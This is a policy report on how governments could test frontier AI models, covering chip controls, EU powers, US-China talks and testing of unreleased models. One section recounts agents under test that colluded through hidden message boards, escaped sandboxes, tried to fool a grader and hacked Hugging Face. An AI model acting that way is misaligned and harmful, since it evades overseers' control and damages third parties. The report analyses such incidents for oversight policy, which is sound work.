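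Chips are easier than software to stop at a border, and few countries can make them. Belfield notes that the leading suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He argues that stockpiling chips helps little, because a company that stops buying new ones soon falls behind. Future chips might need a regularly renewed digital permit to keep working, which would let members penalise a state after it had received the chips.

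The threat of losing access to chips would work on a state that imports them, such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, but not on the United States, whose companies design them and which could withhold them from everyone else. The threat would add little pressure on China, which has faced American chip controls since October 2022. The agreement could offer to relax those controls if China complied, but Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is more likely.

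Washington has also used chips to bargain for other things. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. If China can get chips through a revenue-sharing deal, it has less reason to accept safety tests in exchange for them.

Chip controls also act slowly. They make the next model harder to train, but Heron already exists, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Belfield's plan assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. He accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case for the plan.

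*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes supervision of varying strictness. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, accept audits of their regulators, as in aviation, or allow inspections of large data centres. More intrusive supervision would be harder to agree on. The paper also discusses offering advanced AI from a shared international project to states that join, much as Altman later suggested for his forum. But AI useful enough to persuade states to join may also be dangerous. If the project offered Heron to every state that joined, it would spread the ability that the tests were supposed to contain.

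Ho and colleagues warn that international standards usually take a long time to write, and that a frontier model may be outdated and widely available within a year. A small group of like-minded states could move faster, though it might find other countries harder to recruit later. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group might instead encourage a wider agreement, because outsiders would see that the group could go ahead without them. Aviation and the FATF partly support this view, since states outside a scheme often adopt its rules to keep their access to flights or banks. But small groups have mostly won over states that depended on them more than the reverse.

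### Europe's powers over models on its market

The European Union has the broadest formal powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

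The Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's ordinary interface or for the source code. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

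These powers cover access, restriction and penalties, but they do not require every model to pass a test before release. A developer must notify the Commission that it has a model above the threshold, but can then release it without waiting for approval. If the company sold Heron in Europe, the Commission might start evaluating it only after the attacks had begun. If the company did not sell Heron there, the Commission could not threaten to bar it from the European market, and someone elsewhere could still use it to attack European browsers. The Commission can therefore influence a foreign developer's behaviour, but cannot stop it from releasing a model outside Europe.

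### Washington's order to Anthropic

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly a state can act against a model on its own territory. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on a Tuesday, and that by Friday, 12 June, the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend foreign access. The public could use Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, while Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to selected organisations.

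The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone instead of trying to sort its users by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It adds that businesses could break such an order indirectly if their software automatically sent foreign employees' requests to the model.

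Officials apparently feared that users could bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's help with finding software flaws. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and objected that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Two days earlier, the company had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks.

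Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the jailbreak minor. But the government did not publish its evidence or the standard it had applied, so outsiders could not judge who was right. UK testers have found a jailbreak for every system they have examined, so a rule that banned any model with a jailbreak would ban all of those systems. The government would have needed to show how much extra harm this particular jailbreak made possible.

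In a separate dispute, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a supply-chain blacklist. This does not prove the order was retaliation, and LBC notes that the dispute had shown signs of easing. But a government that buys AI for its armed forces has interests of its own when it decides which models are safe. Written criteria and a right of appeal would protect companies from misuse of the power. They would also help the government by giving other countries more reason to believe its findings.

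The order may also have damaged American influence abroad. MacCarthy calls the result a de facto licensing regime, and argues that foreign governments will be reluctant to give up Chinese models now that they know Washington can switch off American ones overnight. Threatening to withhold access works only on customers who have no alternative, and each threat gives them more reason to look for one.

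### Open weights and the platforms that host them

The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 because it ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on the Tuesday, people around the world would have had copies by the Friday, and no export order or European recall could have retrieved them. A fine might deter the next developer, but only a decision before publication could have kept this model from spreading.

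The US testing framework may not cover Chinese open-weight models, the ones that worry Washington most. The Straits Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that they would be exempt. The framework's text would settle the question, but the White House has not released it. On 3 August it said the framework was final without disclosing the measures or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the framework as a way to test "advanced US AI models", which fits the Straits Times report but does not confirm it.

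An exemption for Chinese companies would be plausible, since a voluntary framework cannot make them hand over unreleased models. The US government could still test Chinese models after release, as the American centre has already done with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But American developers could complain that they delay their models for up to 30 days while Chinese competitors release theirs immediately.

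MacCarthy's plan to bar hosting platforms from offering uncertified foreign models would close part of this gap. The government would need to supervise a few large companies instead of every developer and user, and it could enforce the rule without Beijing's help. A Chinese developer that wanted American customers would have a reason to submit its model early.

The rule would affect many American businesses. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of companies' use of AI through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Airbnb reportedly uses a Chinese open model for customer service. If the rule had made platforms wait for the American assessment of GLM-5.2, law-abiding American companies would have lost a month's use of the model, while hackers could have downloaded it from a site abroad.

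Platforms would also need to know which files a certificate covered. File fingerprints would be little help, because users constantly publish altered versions of popular open models. Testers would soon have a long queue if each version needed its own certificate, but if versions inherited the original's certificate, someone could retrain a certified model to drop its refusals and upload it again. The certificate would therefore have to depend on what a model could do after such retraining. Perhaps few highly capable models would pass, including American ones, and applying the rule only to foreign models would invite the charge of arbitrary discrimination, which trade law forbids.

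A hosting rule would still make dangerous models harder to find and slower to spread, which could stop careless users and some amateurs. It would do little against skilled attackers, who need only one copy. Someone in China would have to test a Chinese model as capable as Heron before publication, and have the power to block it, to keep it from those attackers.

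## Whether the United States and China would take part

Only a country's own government can give a tester the power to hold back that country's models. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but neither had announced that the other could test any of its models.

### The talks so far

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in Britain in November 2023, and their envoys held the first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) reports that the Chinese apparently complained about American chip controls, while the Americans raised China's possible misuse of AI. No second round followed before President Biden left office.

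President Trump took up the idea again in May 2026, when he went to Beijing on the first visit by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and plans for a return visit by President Xi Jinping in the autumn. On AI, the visit produced a plan to start talks. According to Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to produce best practices for keeping advanced models away from "nonstate actors". That aim concerns criminals and terrorists, and it committed neither government to do anything about its own developers.

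Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led a first round of talks on AI in the United States in September, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Trump then lowered expectations for his summit with Xi. He said AI would be a big topic, but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

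After the summit, each government published its own list of results. The Chinese list, in People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an "AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, a next exchange in November 2026, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists the same three items but calls the technology "super intelligence" and puts the next exchange "by" November. Neither list mentions testing. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

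Testing before release first came up publicly as part of the talks on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was one official's expectation, given in prepared remarks to an American audience.

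Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's account of the meeting, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. The account also announces an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent later added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control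 of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement.

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. When a Bloomberg reporter asked for a date in October, China's foreign ministry referred the question to another department, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. United Daily News later reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November. Neither government seems to have published a result by early December. The Korea Times had taken the promised "exchange" to mean the Shenzhen summit itself, so Washington could claim to have kept the September promise even if the officials never met. The next chance is the G20 summit in Miami later in December, where the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao expects Trump and Xi to meet for the fourth time this year.

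### What the announcements would mean for Heron

The word "testing" in Bessent's speech could suggest more than he offered. In the case of Heron, the hypothetical browser-hacking model, his offer falls far short of joint testing:

| Form of cooperation | What Beijing would learn about Heron | Official position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | That it had broken into a Chinese network, if Washington knew and chose to say so | Agreed in September, with no public definition of an incident |
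| Exchanging practices | Nothing, though Chinese testers could use American methods on Chinese models | Bessent "expects" it |
| Sharing results | Its scores, or at least whether it passed | No announcement |
| Submitting models | How it answers China's own questions | No announcement |

Trump did not define his guardrails, so in theory they could include any of these. But he promised them in the same week that he rejected international regulation, which gives his officials little guidance about what to offer.

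The Chinese side may also have a different agenda. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists at least three goals for the November round. The two sides would (1) agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, (2) settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report, and (3) bring more countries into the discussion. The post cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said there was too little time in September for specific questions.

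Testing before release is not on that list, though agreed definitions of risk would help testers too. American and Chinese testers could run identical tests and still report different results if the Americans counted an unauthorised intrusion as loss of control and the Chinese counted it as an ordinary software fault. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, that the talks should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. The timing fits the impression that the governments had made little progress on the subject.

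The choice of negotiators also matters. According to United Daily News, the two governments were preparing the November round within their trade consultations, and a finance minister and a vice premier who also negotiate over tariffs led the first round. They can make decisions that a testing institute cannot, but they also have reason to trade AI concessions for concessions on soybeans or chips. Nobody has announced a meeting between the people who build cyber ranges.

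### Why Washington might join or refuse

The best American reason to join is that a lead over China does not protect the United States for long. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, for instance, matched a four-month-old American model in cyber ability. If a Chinese company published a model as capable as Heron, American hospitals and power companies would be exposed to attacks using it as soon as Chinese ones were. American testers can examine such a model only after its release, but Chinese testers who had learned to build a good cyber range might catch the danger earlier. The United States would benefit from that even if China never shared its test scores.

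Both governments have a similar reason to take part in testing for biological risks, because a pathogen made with one country's model could spread to the other. Bessent's worry about non-state actors applies well here. Helping the other country stop amateurs from making a virus would not strengthen its military.

American officials fear that testing would make the country lose its lead. How much it would lose depends on who has to wait. If every American release waited 30 days for testers and no Chinese release did, the delay would use up a quarter of a four-month lead, or an eighth of an eight-month one. If both countries' developers waited equally long, the gap between their releases would stay the same. Laboratories could also keep training their next models during the wait. The fear is therefore a good argument against a one-sided delay, but a much weaker one against a shared waiting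 period, provided that China keeps to it.

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects that nobody could verify such commitments. He has a point about waiting periods and promises to withhold a model, since researchers say the tools for checking them aren't ready. The objection has less force against an exchange of methods. If Chinese testers described their biology tests and then never used them, the Americans would still have the description. The objection applies partly to incident alerts. A government can keep quiet about an intrusion, but the victim may discover it anyway, and the silence would then count against that government.

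Deeper cooperation also increases the worry about theft. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and expected talks to involve the theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, a Republican senator, supported a dialogue because the two countries need some agreement on the limits of the technology. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, was open to one but wanted details. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, and a laboratory that has accused Chinese firms of copying its models is unlikely to volunteer an unfiltered one to Chinese testers.

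Trump's officials disagree about China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent, who leads the AI talks, has complained that Lutnick's department was too slow to restrict them. The Commerce Department houses the testing centre, so an exchange of testing practices would need both men's departments to cooperate. Trump, whose party lost both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, would also have to defend the exchange. According to Lianhe Zaobao, members of Congress were trying in December to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill, including a requirement that exported chips be able to report their location.

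Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump can approve AI discussions partly because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If he is right, the United States could become less willing to take part as Chinese models improve, when it would have the most to gain from knowing what they can do.

### Why Beijing might join or refuse

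China is exposed to American models at least as much as the United States is to Chinese ones. An OpenAI agent that could get into an Australian government website could have got into a Chinese one. Chinese experts have also begun to name the same dangers as Western experts. The Indian Express reports that version 3.0 of China's voluntary AI safety framework lists as dangers models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, and asks developers to check safety during training.

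Joining would also give China access to testing experience it lacks. The American and British institutes have tested the strongest closed models with their filters off, and Chinese testers have not. Methods from those tests would help them test the closed models that Chinese companies are starting to build.

A dialogue between the two governments also offers China standing, because it presents China as an equal in a field where it is still somewhat behind. Bessent has called the two countries the "AI superpowers". Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other". China's readouts of the September summit repeat the words "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", a condition that most American testing plans do not meet.

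Hassabis's standards body and MacCarthy's certificates would let Americans decide which Chinese models could enter the US market, but give China no say over American ones. A Chinese official who believed every American warning about bioweapons could still refuse to submit a model to a US centre whose duties include securing American dominance of standards, because China would lose less by refusing than by giving Americans a veto over its exports.

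Chip controls make the refusal easier to justify. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, with effect from the day of the meeting. According to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*, Nvidia's interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, including the H200, which Trump had agreed to let approved customers buy. China's foreign ministry called the controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

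China may doubt the motive behind an American request to slow down for safety while the United States restricts the chips China needs to catch up. A 30-day wait for both countries would not change the gap between them, but a long slowdown could keep China behind, and Chinese negotiators would probably ask for chips in return. The United States would then have to decide whether making Chinese models safer was worth making them more capable. The accusation that Chinese firms copied American models also makes agreement harder, because Beijing rejects it and might see any limit on how many questions Chinese testers could ask as a repeat of it.

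### China's own organisation

China also has a rival plan. In July 2025, at an AI conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, open to all countries and probably based in that city. Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea later that year. China presents it mainly as a way to share the technology and help poorer countries use it. The action plan China published at the conference also calls for risk testing and sharing information about threats, so the organisation could eventually become involved in testing.

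The organisation is attractive because joining requires little. A state can join without adopting American standards, and China can offer members open-weight models and training. But open membership would make joint testing harder, because everyone would have to accept the rules and test questions would be hard to keep secret. The organisation would also need American models to test, and Trump's remarks about globalist regulation suggest that he would almost certainly refuse to provide them.

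In September, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether its dialogue with the United States was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China can follow these routes at the same time because none of them yet requires it to submit a model for testing.

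### Whether small steps can come before trust

Supporters of technical cooperation argue that it can begin while the United States and China still distrust each other. Researchers such as Bucknall and Siddiqui consider work on verification suitable for rivals, and there is a precedent in the verification of limits on nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground explosions to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration would not ratify it without better verification, an objection similar to the one Sacks makes about AI. In 1986 private American scientists set up seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In 1988 each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The treaty came into force in 1990 with stricter verification.

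The measurements did not require the two sides to trust each other, and they gave each side evidence about whether the other's promises could be checked. American and Chinese testers could do something similar by testing GLM-5.2, which both already have, on the same cyber range. Neither government would have to reveal a secret model, and each would find out whether the other's testers were competent.

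The precedent has limits because the explosion tests served a treaty that the two superpowers had already signed, their arsenals were roughly equal, and both leaders by then wanted an agreement. The United States and China have no AI treaty that joint testing could make verifiable. In The Straits Times, Chan calls a "grand bargain" or arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

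A hotline for AI incidents is a more modest goal than joint testing. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, calls it "a step in the right direction" for distinguishing accidental intrusions by AI agents from deliberate attacks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts think the September working groups could keep disputes from escalating, though the summit brought no major breakthrough.

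But a channel is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks in the Straits Times article whether the text defines an incident and who will staff each end of the channel. The 2015 agreement between Xi and Barack Obama also gives reason for caution. They promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking and set up a hotline and regular meetings. American security firms saw fewer such intrusions for a while, but by 2018 a senior National Security Agency official said that China was no longer keeping the promise.

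Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably narrowed after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, and that the Chinese "don't really know who they can talk to" in a divided US administration. She also asked how the two sides could discuss anything broader if they could not deliver their tariff deal, which covers $30 billion of goods in each direction and was still unfinished. In one respect, tariffs are harder to agree on than a shared description of a cyber test, because every tariff cut hurts some domestic producer. Her doubt applies more strongly to sharing results or submitting models, where companies would have something to lose.

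The United States and China therefore seem fairly likely to exchange testing practices, which could improve domestic testing in both countries. There is much less reason to expect this exchange to lead them to submit models for joint testing. The Geneva talks of 2024 also began with general discussion of risk, and no second meeting followed. A joint exercise with named testers and published scores would be a better sign this time, but neither government has announced one.

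### Britain, Europe and everyone else

Britain is a possible go-between. It brought the United States and China together at Bletchley Park, and its AI Security Institute has tested both American and Chinese models. But the White House interrupted the institute's access to new American models in September, and the institute has assessed a Chinese model jointly with the Americans. Beijing could reasonably doubt that the institute would report an embarrassing result about an American model. The institute could still publish methods for both sides to use, without either having to accept its verdicts.

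If Heron and a Chinese rival were both on the European market, the European Commission could evaluate them by the same method without American or Chinese permission. This would produce the first comparable official results that neither government controlled, though perhaps only after release. A Chinese company might accept a European evaluation more readily than an American one, because the EU has no laboratory at the top of the field to protect. The French company Mistral would dispute that description, and American companies might suspect that Europe had an interest in slowing them down.

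States without frontier developers have the least influence. The incident channel connects Washington and Beijing, so if Heron broke into a hospital in Australia or Kenya, the September agreement would not oblige either government to notify the country affected. Such states can contribute testers, as Kenya and Singapore have done in the institutes' network, and they could join both an American forum and China's organisation. They might also host a neutral testing facility. Singapore would be an obvious candidate, but the facility would need advanced chips, and the American rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to ship them to Singapore unless the company is headquartered in the United States.

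## Models that are used without being released

If the United States and China ever submitted models to each other's testers, they would presumably submit the ones their companies were about to sell. But a model can do harm before it is sold, or even if it is never sold. Heron, the hypothetical browser-hacking model, could attack a network while its developer was still training it, and an intelligence service could use it for years without the public hearing of it.

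### The stages at which a model can act

A model may pass through five stages. During training, the company adjusts the model's weights, partly by having it carry out tasks with real software tools, so even an unfinished model can act on other computers. In internal use, the company's staff use the model, for instance to write code or build the next model. In restricted supply, the company provides it to selected customers. In classified use, armed forces or intelligence agencies use it on networks closed to everyone else. After public release, anyone can use or download it. A model can stop at any stage, and an army may get it before the public does.

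| Stage | Who can use the model | Would a pre-release test come first? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody yet, though the model may already act through its tools | No |
| Internal use | The company's staff | No |
| Restricted supply | Selected customers | Only if the rule counts this as release |
| Classified use | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | Only if the government asks for one, or the public version went through one earlier |
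| Public release | Anyone, or any paying customer | Yes |

A rule that applied only to public release would not cover restricted supply, in which only selected customers get a model. Under such a rule, the customers who got Mythos 5 and the early GPT-5.6 in June could have used an untested model for months.

Internal use matters more as models do more of AI companies' work. Claude already "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, according to a list of criticisms of the company that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In November the non-profit evaluator METR reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes one of Anthropic's founders saying that METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models.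 Outsiders would have had trouble measuring that acceleration from released models alone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence that an unreleased model can do damage comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both safety organisations.

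The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and was supposed to have no contact with the others. But they could all fetch software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted, which gave them a way to communicate.

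The problem had started two months earlier, in training. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet task tried to break through Artifactory to reach web links that it needed but could not open. On 12 May another agent left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they had a working message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and one agent using the message board.

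On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A security alert the next day led staff to the message board, but the people on call said there was no need to stop the test. The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

A day later the agents had a new message board, this time with messages hidden in folder names. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents had used it by the end of 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. They had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject those answers. So they looked for a way to fool the grader.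 Some thought Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the grader worked.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next morning it uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose other data, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to help. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and more than 90% of the 533 active on the board during that phase joined quickly. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway to help their "peers" and the search for a way to cheat.

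In under 13 hours, the attackers went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrative access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 of the site's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July.

The count of agents and the explanation of their motives have some outside support. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what they note. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the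 history of the message board in May, although it had little reason to invent warnings it had failed to act on.

### Why a release test would have come too late

OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model it had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Only a few of its staff used the model, and the company never intended to release it. A law requiring a test 30 days before release would have set no deadline for testing this model, because it had no release date.

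GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and outsiders could have learned something from testing it. METR had found in June that Sol cheated more than other public models. A regulator who read that result might have worried about OpenAI's next models, but would have had no right to see them. Even if OpenAI had planned to sell the research model, a test of the finished version would have come after agents in training had reached the internet. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that testing a final version could not have caught the problem. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, but OpenAI's dates support it.

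Earlier tests would not have been enough either, because OpenAI already had warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several of these warnings and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise in early July how important the message board was. A tester who found the same thing would have needed a way to reach those leaders, and perhaps the power to stop the runs. Starting the tests earlier would not have made them safe, since the agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. A test with the filters off is a use of the model, so it needs as much containment as any other use.

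### Evaluators inside the company

In June, before the attack, Dario Amodei called for mandatory release tests by qualified outsiders and compared models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they ship, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By September he was asking for more than release tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training methods as well as finished models. He cites banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

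An evaluator inside OpenAI might have seen the forbidden internet access in May, or asked on 27 June why the test was still running. But evaluators as Amodei describes them would have no power to stop anything. They could warn the leaders OpenAI's staff had failed to alert, and publish a report if the warning changed nothing.

Anthropic started on 15 October by admitting a team from METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to those without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological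 part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. These questions are far more relevant to the July attack than a release test would be. But Sam Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-like access, and Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the pilot falls short. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

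Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and has no obligation to keep them. Accenture, the first partner it named, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had objected to such commercial ties in an open letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants embedded evaluators written into law, which could settle who appoints and pays them.

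Secrecy is harder to prevent by law. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report on how fast the company was developing AI. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster. He may well be right, but readers still have to take METR's conclusions partly on trust, and a foreign government would be less willing to do that than an American one.

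Pressure on releases could also lead companies to keep more of their activity internal. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that, after Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If a company did so, release testers would see fewer of its models, leaving more for embedded evaluators to monitor.

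METR's access at Anthropic also excludes customer data and the design of the model. Customer data presumably includes what an intelligence agency asks Claude to do, so even an evaluator inside the company would learn little about classified use.

### What a "military model" can be

People who talk about secret military models may mean anything from an ordinary chatbot behind a locked door to a system that no company has ever seen. The public evidence is strong for some kinds and absent for others:

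| Kind of model | How it differs from what the public can use | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public model on a classified network | Same weights, with secret users and data | Documented | Military use documented, networks unclear |
| The same model with altered safeguards | It refuses less, or runs without some filters | Documented | Easy with open weights, but no confirmed case |
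| A version fine-tuned on secret data | New weights, perhaps with new abilities | Reported plans | A published prototype, not known to use secret data |
| A model a company supplies only to its government | The public cannot obtain it at all | Documented | Plausible, given the army's private suppliers |
| A model the state trains itself | No company need be involved | No frontier model publicly known | No frontier model publicly known |

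GenAI.mil, the best-known American military system, is unclassified. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 to give its roughly three million military and civilian staff chatbots for unclassified work. It began with a government edition of Google's Gemini and later added models from xAI and OpenAI. GenAI.mil is good evidence that soldiers and office staff use commercial models on a large scale, but not that the military has stronger models than the public.

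Some public models are used on classified networks. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a cloud with no connection to the internet. The model could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them, so its weights stayed the same. In 2025 Los Alamos, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, installed an OpenAI reasoning model on its Venado supercomputer, which it was moving to a classified network.

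Claude Gov shows how a company can change a model for such customers. Anthropic announced these models in June 2025 and offers them only to customers who work in classified environments. It said that agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them. According to the company, the models work better with intelligence documents, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data, and refuse less often when handling classified material. An analyst who asks about a captured weapons manual has a legitimate reason to want fewer refusals. Anthropic said the models went through the same safety testing as its other models, but outsiders cannot buy one to check this.

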